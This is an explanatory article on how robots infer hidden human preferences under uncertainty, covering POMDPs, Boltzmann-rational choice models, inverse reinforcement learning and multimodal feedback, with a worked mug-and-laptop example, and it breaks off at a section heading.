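# How robots infer hidden human preferences and act while uncertain about them

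## The problem and the basic probability model

Preference inference, in robotics and AI, is the problem of estimating what a person wants from what they do, say or correct, so that a machine can act on the estimate. This is difficult because no sensor measures preferences. A camera can locate a cup and a force sensor can register a push, but neither reading shows which outcome the person would like. The usual approach, which comes from statistics, is to treat the preference as an unknown quantity, assign a probability to each value it might have, update those probabilities as evidence comes in, and choose actions that account for the remaining uncertainty.

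Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk to its owner, and a laptop sits directly between them. The arm can pass over the laptop, which is faster but risks a spill, or go around it, which is slower but safer. Some owners would prefer the faster path and others the safer one, but the robot does not know which its owner prefers.

Researchers have used versions of this task for years. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the running example is an arm that brings a mug down from a cabinet. A person sitting nearby can push the arm if it does the job wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop, a person and a few objects that should not matter, such as an apple.

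### States, actions and rewards

A *state* (s) describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to predict what may happen next. For the arm, it includes the position and speed of each joint. An *action* (a) is something the robot can do in a state. It can be as fine as a set of motor torques or as coarse as a whole route across the desk. A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of states and actions along a complete route. A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, with higher numbers for actions that are better for the owner.

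Two more ingredients turn this into a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of choice over time. One is a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The other is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and to solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

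$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

An ordinary MDP has a known reward function. The mug robot has a family of candidate reward functions and does not know which one is its owner's. The *preference parameter* θ identifies one of them, so the reward becomes R(s, a; θ). With two kinds of owner and two routes, the whole family fits in a small table.

| Owner (θ) | Detour | Short route |
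|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0 |
| Hurried | 0 | 1 |

In working systems θ is usually a list of weights on *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum, θ · φ, where φ lists the feature values. The table has this form if the features are clearance from the laptop and speed, with φ = (1, 0) for the detour and φ = (0, 1) for the short route. A cautious owner then has weights (2, 0) and a hurried one (0, 1). The simulated coffee task that Merker and colleagues use has four features that matter: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. It also has four distractor objects whose true weight is zero, and the robot has to work out all eight weights.

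Losey and colleagues add one term to the weighted sum to penalize the person's effort. Without this term, a robot could score well by letting the person push it through the task.

### Making the preference part of the hidden state

If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary MDP. Since it does not, Losey and colleagues include θ in the state, which becomes a pair (x, θ). The robot can see x, the physical situation, but only the person knows θ. An MDP in which part of the state is hidden is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

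A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, survey robot applications in which the hidden part of the state might be an object's centre of mass or the intentions of a pedestrian at a crossing. For the mug robot, the observations are the owner's actions, so the observation model is a *human model*, P(o | θ), which gives the probability of each signal o from an owner with preference θ. A robot that treated pushes as meaningless bumps would give each push the same probability whatever θ was, so it would learn nothing about θ from them.

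The robot never sees the whole state, so it cannot choose actions based on the true state. Instead, it keeps a *belief*, b(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. Lauri and colleagues explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the robot's history, meaning that the robot could delete its record of past actions and observations without losing anything relevant to its next choice. A solution to a POMDP is therefore a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

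This model assumes θ stays fixed throughout the task. Losey and colleagues make this assumption but acknowledge that people's objectives can change between tasks and even from day to day.

### Choosing with a belief

Suppose most owners are in a hurry, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 on "cautious". This starting belief is the *prior*. The expected reward of each route is its reward under each θ, weighted by the belief:

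- detour: 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5
- short route: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

The short route looks better, so the robot takes it. In symbols, the robot picks

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, R(a;\theta)$$

Under the value-learning rule, a robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its belief about human preferences. *Value learning*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" with suggesting this approach. Dewey argued against agents that simply maximize a reward signal, since the signal can diverge from the values it was supposed to represent. He proposed instead an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability.

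Dewey's own rule is more general than the line above. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on the same forum, puts it in words. The agent runs through every possible future history of its actions and observations. It scores each one using the distribution over utility functions that it *would* hold if that future came about, and weights the score by how likely its action makes that future:

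$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here h is a complete history and U is a candidate utility function. The inner probability depends on h, so an action scores higher if it would reveal the owner's wishes while the robot can still act on them. When the robot has only one choice to make and can learn nothing more before making it, as with the mug, the long rule reduces to the short one.

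The table also determines when the robot should switch routes. If p is the probability of "cautious", the detour has an expected value of 2p and the short route 1 − p, so the detour is better once p passes one third. Below one third, the exact value of p doesn't affect what the robot does. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, make the same observation about models in general, that an agent doesn't need to know the exact values if the same action is best under all the likely models.

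The one-third threshold assumes that a cautious owner gains twice as much from getting the right route as a hurried owner does. If the 2 in the table were a 1, the threshold would be one half. Adding rewards across different values of θ only makes sense if they share a scale, which someone has to choose.

### Learning from one observation

Now the robot watches the owner carry a mug across the same desk and go around the laptop. This is evidence of caution, but it's unclear how strong, since a hurried person might also go around now and then.

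The most common answer is the Boltzmann model. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a';\theta))}$$

The person is more likely to choose a better option, but never certain to. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably they choose it. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

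With β = 1, a cautious owner takes the detour with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), about 0.88. A hurried owner takes it with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹), about 0.27. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the prior:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

For "cautious" the numerator is 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22, and for "hurried" it is 0.27 × 0.75 = 0.20. Dividing 0.22 by the total of 0.42 gives a new probability of about 0.52 that the owner is cautious. The detour is now worth about 1.04 and the short route about 0.48, so the robot takes the detour. If the owner had instead carried the mug straight over the laptop, the probability of "cautious" would have dropped to about 0.05.

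A single observation reversed the robot's choice, but this result depended on β, which the robot did not observe. With β = 0.1, the same detour would raise the belief only from 0.25 to about 0.28, and the robot would still take the short route. With β = 5, the belief would rise to 0.98. The calculation separately assumes that the owner wants the robot to do what the owner does in person, which seems reasonable for mugs and laptops. Pushes, answers and spoken commands each need their own version of the human model.

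### Where the model came from

Economists used the formula for noisy choice well before roboticists did. In 1971 the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast travel by modelling the choices of individual people, while planners at the time modelled flows between city zones. In Access Magazine, McFadden traces the idea to work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. His team tested the approach on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden adds that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would keep using buses. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that a model describes people's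 behaviour correctly.

John Rust extended McFadden's model in 1987 from single choices to sequences of them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the economists' formula and the one used in machine learning are the same, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the same equivalence. To derive the formula, suppose each option's value is the sum of a part the observer can model, Q(a), and a part only the chooser sees, ε(a), and that the chooser always takes the option with the highest value. If the hidden parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with spread σ, the choices look random to the observer, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/σ), which is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/σ.

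Economists and roboticists interpret the randomness differently, though. Economists assume that the person makes no mistakes but has reasons the observer cannot see. Roboticists tend to describe a person who is trying to choose the right action and sometimes fails. A hurried owner who goes around the laptop may have made a mistake, or may be avoiding a cable that the robot has not noticed. The robot updates its belief the same way in both cases.

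POMDPs came to assistive robots through work on spoken dialogue. Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, built a dialogue system whose hidden state was the user's intention, and found that it made fewer mistakes than an MDP version under the same noise. Doshi and Roy, in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, took the same approach for a robotic wheelchair that might mishear "copy machine" as "coffee machine", but they also treated the user's preferences as hidden. In their simplest version, a user could mind wrong turns a lot or a little, and mind unnecessary questions a lot or a little, which makes four possible values of θ. One reason they inferred these preferences was that, in a small set of lab tests, they found it hard to explain to people how to enter reward numbers that would produce the behaviour they wanted.

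Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, tried to learn a wheelchair user's reward function from examples of the right action. They recorded 263 spoken phrases from seven people, but in the learning experiments a simulated expert with a known reward function supplied the right actions. The results therefore show that the inference can work, but show little about how well it would work with real users. Other POMDP assistants of the period worked in healthcare, including one by Jesse Hoey and colleagues that prompted people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed a general approach that treats every signal from a human teacher, from words to eye gaze, as an observation, and everything the teacher wants to convey as hidden state.

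In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addressed how to recover a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. The paper also identified a difficulty the field still faces, that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Seven years later, Ramachandran and Amir computed a probability distribution over all the possible reward functions instead of selecting one. This is the b(θ) of the mug example on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of.

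Dewey's proposal brought the idea into AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argued that a superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might not match what its makers intended. One response, he argued, is to build a system that learns what to value.

### What divides the approaches

Most researchers in these traditions would accept the mug calculation within its limits, but they hold four different views on how much uncertainty the robot should keep when it makes a decision.

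A robot can fit a single best estimate of θ and act as if it were true, or skip the preference model and learn behaviour directly. This is fast, which matters when a robot arm has to respond while someone is pushing it. The robot can also ask the person before acting, when the answer could change its choice enough to justify the interruption. A more demanding approach is to plan with the whole belief over θ, including what the robot expects to learn as it acts. The last approach treats assistance as a game in which the person also chooses actions, taking into account what the robot doesn't know.

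These approaches can lead to different actions even in the mug example. Suppose the probability that the owner is cautious is 0.4. A robot that acts on its best guess assumes the owner is hurried and carries the coffee over the laptop, for an expected reward of 0.6. A robot that averages over both possibilities goes around the laptop, for an expected reward of 0.8.

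## How human behaviour is turned into evidence about preferences

The mug robot could learn from a detour because its human model gave the probability that each kind of owner would go around the laptop. Every approach needs such a model, except those that copy behaviour without estimating preferences. But the mug robot's model covered only the choice between two routes for carrying a mug. The owner might instead push the robot's arm, press the off switch, answer a question or say "careful", and the reward table has no entries for pushes or words.

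### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one recipe for all of these signals. The robot treats whatever the person did as a choice c from a set of options C, even if nobody ever listed the options. It then maps each option to a trajectory, ψ(c), because a reward function can score the path of an arm but can't score a shove or a sentence. The Boltzmann formula does the rest:

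$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\psi(c);\theta))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\psi(c');\theta))}$$

If an option maps to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

The sum in the denominator matters as much as the numerator, because a push is evidence only in comparison with the pushes the person could have given instead. The robot usually has to guess what those were. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a person giving a demonstration can choose from far more options than a robot could display, but the robot may infer the wrong reward if it guesses those options wrongly.

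They also give a reason for using the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the robot knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average of ε. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the Boltzmann distribution is the most spread-out of them, so it adds no further assumption. Each ε corresponds to one β. In the mug table, a cautious owner with β = 1 takes the wrong route about 12 percent of the time and loses 2 each time, so ε is about 0.24. This gives β a concrete meaning, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes follow the formula.

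### What each signal can reveal

Here ξ is a trajectory and ξ_R is the one the robot was planning to follow.

| Signal | Options | Mapping | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself | $\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi} e^{\beta R(\xi)}}$ |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself | $\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}$ |
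| Physical correction | Every push Δq the person could have given | The robot's plan, bent by the push | $\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q)}}{\sum_{\Delta q'} e^{\beta R(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q')}}$ |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | The plan up to the press, then standing still; or the whole plan | $\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_{\text{off}})}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_{\text{off}})} + e^{\beta R(\xi_R)}}$ |
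| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | All the pasts that end in that state, averaged | $\frac{e^{\beta \bar{R}(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta \bar{R}(s')}}$ |

A demonstration and a comparison have the same likelihood when only two routes exist, but differ when there are many. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where the reward depends on walking on a rug, dirtying it and reaching a goal. One demonstration rules out rewards that favour the rug, favour dirt or penalize the goal, because the alternatives include paths that graze the rug and paths that never reach the goal. A comparison between paths around and across the rug rules out only rewards that favour the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so the answer gives no information about whether the goal matters.

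A physical correction needs a more elaborate mapping, because a push moves the arm at one moment and the robot has to work out what the push implies for the rest of the path. The robot keeps the start and end points fixed and bends the path smoothly through the new position, with the matrix A controlling how far the bend spreads. Because every option ends in the same place, the robot can't learn from a push whether the owner wants the mug delivered at all. A push can also change several features at once. Pushing the mug away from the laptop may bring it closer to the owner's sleeve, and the robot can't tell from the push alone which change the owner wanted.

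Pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping and letting the robot continue. Suppose the arm is heading over the laptop, and a stopped arm is worth 1 to a cautious owner, whose laptop stays dry, and 0 to a hurried one. With β = 1, a cautious owner presses the switch with probability 0.73 and a hurried owner with probability 0.27. A press therefore raises the belief in "cautious" from 0.25 to about 0.48. The press shows that stopping was better than going on, but not what the owner would have liked instead. (Whether the robot has any reason to leave the switch working is a separate question.)

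The recipe extends to spoken instructions, which map to all the trajectories consistent with them. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves, but a person who wanted a motionless robot would probably have said so. The sum over the other sentences the person could have said accounts for this. Studies have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues map praise to what the robot did and criticism to what the person had expected.

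Numerical ratings fit less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which writes six kinds of feedback in this form, maps every rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory. All the ratings then have equal reward and equal probability under the basic formula, so a learner needs an extra rule to get information from the score.

### Evidence left in a room

A robot can learn something even when the person has gone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase standing in the way. The vase is intact. If Alice didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over at some point, so its survival is evidence that she does care. In their version, the likelihood of the current state s₀ adds up the probabilities of all the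 pasts that could have produced it:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The entry in the table is a close relative that averages the rewards of those pasts before taking the exponential.

Shah and colleagues found the reward parameters θ that made the observed state most likely, added the resulting reward to the one Alice had stated, and tested the sum in five small grid worlds. The robot walked around the vase. It also picked apples without being told to, after seeing two apples in a basket, and delivered a battery to a toy train that would otherwise have stopped. Two other methods, which penalize the robot for changing things, protected the vase but did not pick the apples, and they let the train run down when the stated reward did not include it.

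The method failed on a vase that stood far from Alice's usual path. Alice would not have broken that vase whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing from seeing it intact and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she would have had to avoid the vase.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that the state of a room is informative about preferences for things that take effort to bring about or maintain. A vase gathers dust under almost any preferences, so a dusty vase reveals little. This is a problem when an untidy person asks a robot to clean up, because the state of the room gives the robot no reason to value tidiness.

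The grid-world robot had an exact model of its environment and a hand-written list of features. It also had to assume how long Alice had been acting, because if she had collected only two apples in a hundred steps, she couldn't have wanted apples very much. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact model and hand-written features with learned ones, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That state came from an optimal policy, though, so it was much clearer evidence than the state of a real living room would be.

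### Updating and storing the belief

Demonstrations usually consist of many small actions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each action as a separate choice:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s, a; \theta))$$

Here Q* is the total discounted reward the person can get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The robot multiplies these probabilities over all the steps it saw and then applies Bayes' rule as before. This assumes the person is pursuing the reward, not exploring, and chooses actions by the same rule throughout.

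In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, a large reward at any of three different states would explain what the expert does, so the prior matters. They suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at the low and high ends when the task has a goal.

They also proved that a fixed policy's expected value under the belief equals its value under the average reward function, because the policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. A robot that will learn nothing more can therefore average its candidate reward functions and solve one ordinary MDP. If it expects to learn more, this shortcut no longer gives the best plan.

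Robots store their beliefs about a person's preferences in three main ways. The simplest is a finite list of hypotheses, each with a probability. Jeon and colleagues used 1,371 settings of three weights in a robot-arm example. Such a list is easy to update, but it grows quickly with the number of weights. The coffee task of Merker and colleagues has eight weights, so trying ten values for each would produce 100 million hypotheses.

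Another option is to keep a collection of sampled reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, collects them by taking a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward function and moves there if the neighbour is more probable than the current one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. PolicyWalk recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm on simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts.

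The drawback is that checking each new reward function requires working out the optimal behaviour for it, and the walk may need thousands of checks. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that walks through Q-values and computes the rewards from them, which takes much less computation than deriving Q-values from rewards. The sampler scaled better than PolicyWalk and also worked in continuous spaces.

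The fastest option is a Gaussian. If the robot ignores correlations, it needs only a mean and a variance for each weight, or sixteen numbers for the coffee task. But a Gaussian has one peak, so it can't represent the belief that the owner is protecting either the laptop or the sleeve and probably not both. Ramachandran and Amir say that beliefs about rewards typically have several peaks.

### Combining a remark with a push

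If the owner pushes a robot's arm and says "keep it away from the laptop", the remark can make clear why they pushed it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the push and the remark using a Gaussian belief about the owner's preferences.

A language model (GPT-4o in their experiments) reads the remark along with the changes in features that the push produced. It returns three things for each feature i: whether the remark concerns the feature at all (r, either 0 or 1), how much the weight should change (μ), and how confident it is in that change (m, between 0 and 1). The robot then updates each weight by

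$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\, \Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

ΔΦ is how much the push changes the feature. The variance σ² measures how unreliable the remark is, and it shrinks as m rises. Λ measures how strongly the robot keeps a feature's weight near its old value. It is very large for features the remark doesn't concern, so their weights hardly change.

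Suppose the push increased the laptop-distance feature by 0.4 and the language model outputs an increase of 2 in that feature's weight. With Λ = 1 and the paper's formula for σ² at its simplest setting, a confidence of 0.5 raises the weight by about 1.2, halfway between 0.4 and 2. The increase is about 1.98 at a confidence of 0.9, where nearly all of it comes from the remark, and about 0.42 at a confidence of 0.1, where nearly all of it comes from the push.

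Abi Nader and colleagues get a rule this simple by leaving out the sum over alternative pushes and treating the push as a nudge in the direction of ΔΦ. After each correction, they rebuild the Gaussian around the new estimate, with a width that depends on the latest remark, so the robot doesn't become more certain as corrections accumulate. It plans with its current best estimate.

In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP, a reduction of 56 percent. The QuickLAP abstract reports a reduction of over 70 percent, but the results varied a lot between scenarios. In a driving simulator, the reduction was 70 percent on a road with one traffic cone, 87 percent with a puddle added, and 23 percent on a three-lane road with a cone, a puddle and another car. Specific remarks helped more than vague ones. The average error was 0.17 after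 "steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 after "be careful".

A version that updated only from the language model's output did about as well in these simulations, although the model's input still included what the push had changed. But when fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and spoken remarks, the full system had significantly lower error than pushes alone or language alone. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the robot's features, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

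Participants found QuickLAP more understandable than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The experimenters showed them which driving behaviour to teach, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned preference rather than how well the system inferred their own. Each correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, which is slow for a car.

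### How much to trust the person

All of these likelihoods depend on β. Suppose a cautious owner makes one mistake and carries the mug over the laptop. With β = 1, the robot's belief in "cautious" falls from 0.25 to 0.05, which a few later detours can raise again. With β = 5, it falls to about 1 in 66,000, because the robot assumes that a cautious owner would almost never do this.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved the general version. As the assumed β rises, the belief concentrates on fewer reward functions. If the person made a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially:

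$$P(c \mid \theta^{*}) \le \exp\big(-\beta\,[R(c^{*};\theta^{*}) - R(c;\theta^{*})]\big)$$

Here c is what the person chose, c* is a better option and θ* is the person's true preference. Setting β too low is less harmful than setting it too high. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality worked better in grid worlds than overestimating it. Underestimating can still be harmful, though. With β = 0.1, the mug robot learned too little from the detour to change its route.

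Estimating β from ordinary behaviour is difficult because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem with a calibration stage, in which they give the person a known reward function to pursue, record the choices, and pick the β that makes those choices most likely. In simulation, calibrating with four such reward functions and five responses to each worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, it worked much better than assuming β = 1. The fitted β also helped when simulated people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is artificial, and a deployed robot might have to estimate β and the reward together.

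Modelling one person may also require more than one β. Guiding a heavy robot arm through a whole task is harder than saying which of two videos looks better, so demonstrations may call for a lower β than comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to language models trained on people's choices between answers. It varies β from one choice to the next, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less.

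### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann formula has another problem, which no value of β can fix. Its denominator counts every option separately, even though a robot arm has endless nearly identical ones.

In the mug example, seeing the owner take the detour raised the belief in "cautious" to 0.52. Now suppose the planner lists ten detours that differ by a millimetre, alongside the one short route. Under the formula, a hurried owner's chance of taking some detour rises from 27 to 79 percent, just because the list contains more detours. The same behaviour by the owner is then weak evidence of caution and raises the belief only to 0.29. That is below the one-third threshold, so the robot takes the short route.

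Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people choose this way. They showed online participants a grid with one path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5 percent chose left. A separate group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent would now choose left, but 41 percent did. Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by how many similar trajectories surround it:

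$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi;\theta))}{\sum_{\xi'} \text{similarity}(\xi, \xi')}$$

LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The result counts against the Boltzmann figure, but with 37 people in the second group, it is too imprecise to confirm the LESS figure.

Bobu and colleagues then had twelve people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. A robot can't sum over every possible arm movement, so it uses a sample, and different samples can lead to different beliefs about the person's preferences. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent beliefs than the Boltzmann model when the sample had 100 trajectories or fewer, but there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. More consistent beliefs aren't necessarily more accurate,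 and the researchers couldn't check accuracy because nobody knew these people's true weights.

### Using several signals together

If signals are independent once θ is known, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, using a separate β for each kind of signal. For example, when an owner demonstrates the detour, the robot's belief in "cautious" rises from 0.25 to 0.52. When the owner later switches off an arm heading over the laptop, it rises to about 0.75.

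The independence assumption fails when the owner can choose which signal to give. Someone who could have nudged the arm but switched it off instead has implied that no nudge would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues model this as two choices, in which the person picks a kind of signal and then a specific signal of that kind. In a simulated world with lava, this let the robot rule out more reward functions from the same data. But when the simulated person picked the kind of signal at random, a robot that treated the choice as meaningful did worse. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the choice for people who show little sign of making it deliberately.

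The most informative type of human feedback depends on how much feedback the robot will get. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops from a teacher who never makes mistakes. With five of each in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most and emergency stops least. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it down most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones, while a demonstration shows only that one path is better than all others from the same starting point.

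This fits an earlier finding by Jeon and colleagues that demonstrations are best at the start and comparisons are better for fine-tuning. But both results assume error-free answers. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are noisy enough, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if both have the same β. A robot that always asks for demonstrations first could therefore be using the less informative signal when its teacher makes many errors.

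Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. If every route across a desk passes equally close to the owner, no feedback given at that desk can show how much the owner minds hot coffee passing nearby. Their algorithm therefore picks a few environments that expose different trade-offs, then chooses the feedback to give in each. In simulation, the resulting rewards led to near-optimal behaviour in environments the learner had never seen, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. The teacher in these tests already knew the true reward function, which a robot's designer would not.

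With random feedback, a robot in a world with lava unexpectedly learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons between paths. This was because the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

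## First view: fit one estimate, or skip the preference model

Keeping a belief over θ up to date takes computing time, and a robot arm has very little of it while someone's hand is on the arm. For one common kind of reward function, the robot can act just as well on a single value of θ and discard the rest of the distribution.

### When the average is enough

Ramachandran and Amir's shortcut of planning with an average reward function takes two lines to prove when the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ). Here Φ(ξ) adds up the features along the trajectory ξ. Write θ̄ for the mean of the belief. Then

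$$\mathbb{E}_b[R(\xi;\theta)] = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\big(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)\big)$$

$$= \Big(\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\theta\Big) \cdot \Phi(\xi) = R(\xi;\bar{\theta})$$

This holds for every trajectory, so the best trajectory under the mean is also the best one under the whole belief.

In the mug example, a probability of 0.4 on "cautious" gives mean weights of 0.8 for clearance and 0.6 for speed. A robot planning with those weights correctly takes the detour. The estimate has to be the mean, because planning with the most probable θ, "hurried", leads to the worse route. No real owner has the mean weights, but this doesn't affect the choice.

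The argument fails if the robot can learn more about its owner before it acts. Finding out which kind of owner it has would raise its expected reward from 0.8 to 1.4 (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1). A robot that has kept only the mean can't calculate this gain, because the mean would be the same if it were certain that its owner's weights were 0.8 and 0.6, and then it would have nothing to find out.

The mean is also not enough if the robot is risk-averse. Suppose the arm could put the mug down at the near edge of the desk, which is worth 0.7 to either owner. The detour has a higher expected reward, but it's worth nothing to a hurried owner, so a cautious designer might prefer the certain 0.7. Caution is most attractive when a mistake is permanent, such as soaking a laptop. The mean doesn't capture the spread of possible outcomes, so it can't justify choosing the near edge.

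Finally, the reward may not be linear in θ. Suppose θ is the place where the owner wants the mug, either by the left hand or by the right, and the reward is 1 if the robot puts the mug within ten centimetres of it and 0 otherwise. A robot that plans for the average of the two places will put the mug in the middle of the keyboard and get no reward.

### Fitting weights to demonstrations

The standard way to get a single estimate from demonstrations is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It uses the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights:

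$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi'))$$

"Maximum entropy" means that this is the most spread-out distribution with the same average features. Fitting it is a maximum-likelihood problem, as van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, describe it. The robot looks for the θ that makes the N observed trajectories most probable. The log-likelihood and its gradient are

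$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_i) - N \log Z(\theta)$$

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(\xi_i) - N\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\Phi(\xi)]$$

The gradient is the observed feature total minus the expected total under the model. If the person kept farther from the laptop than the current weights predict, the weight on clearance goes up.

Suppose an owner takes the detour on eight carries out of ten. With both weights at zero, the model predicts five detours, so the gradient is +3 for clearance and −3 for speed. The weights stop changing when the model predicts eight detours, which happens when the clearance weight exceeds the speed weight by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the owner had taken the detour all ten times, no finite weights would match, and the gap would keep growing unless something, such as a prior, limited it.

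Eighty detours out of a hundred would also give 1.39. The estimate keeps no record of how much evidence produced it.

### Learning from a push

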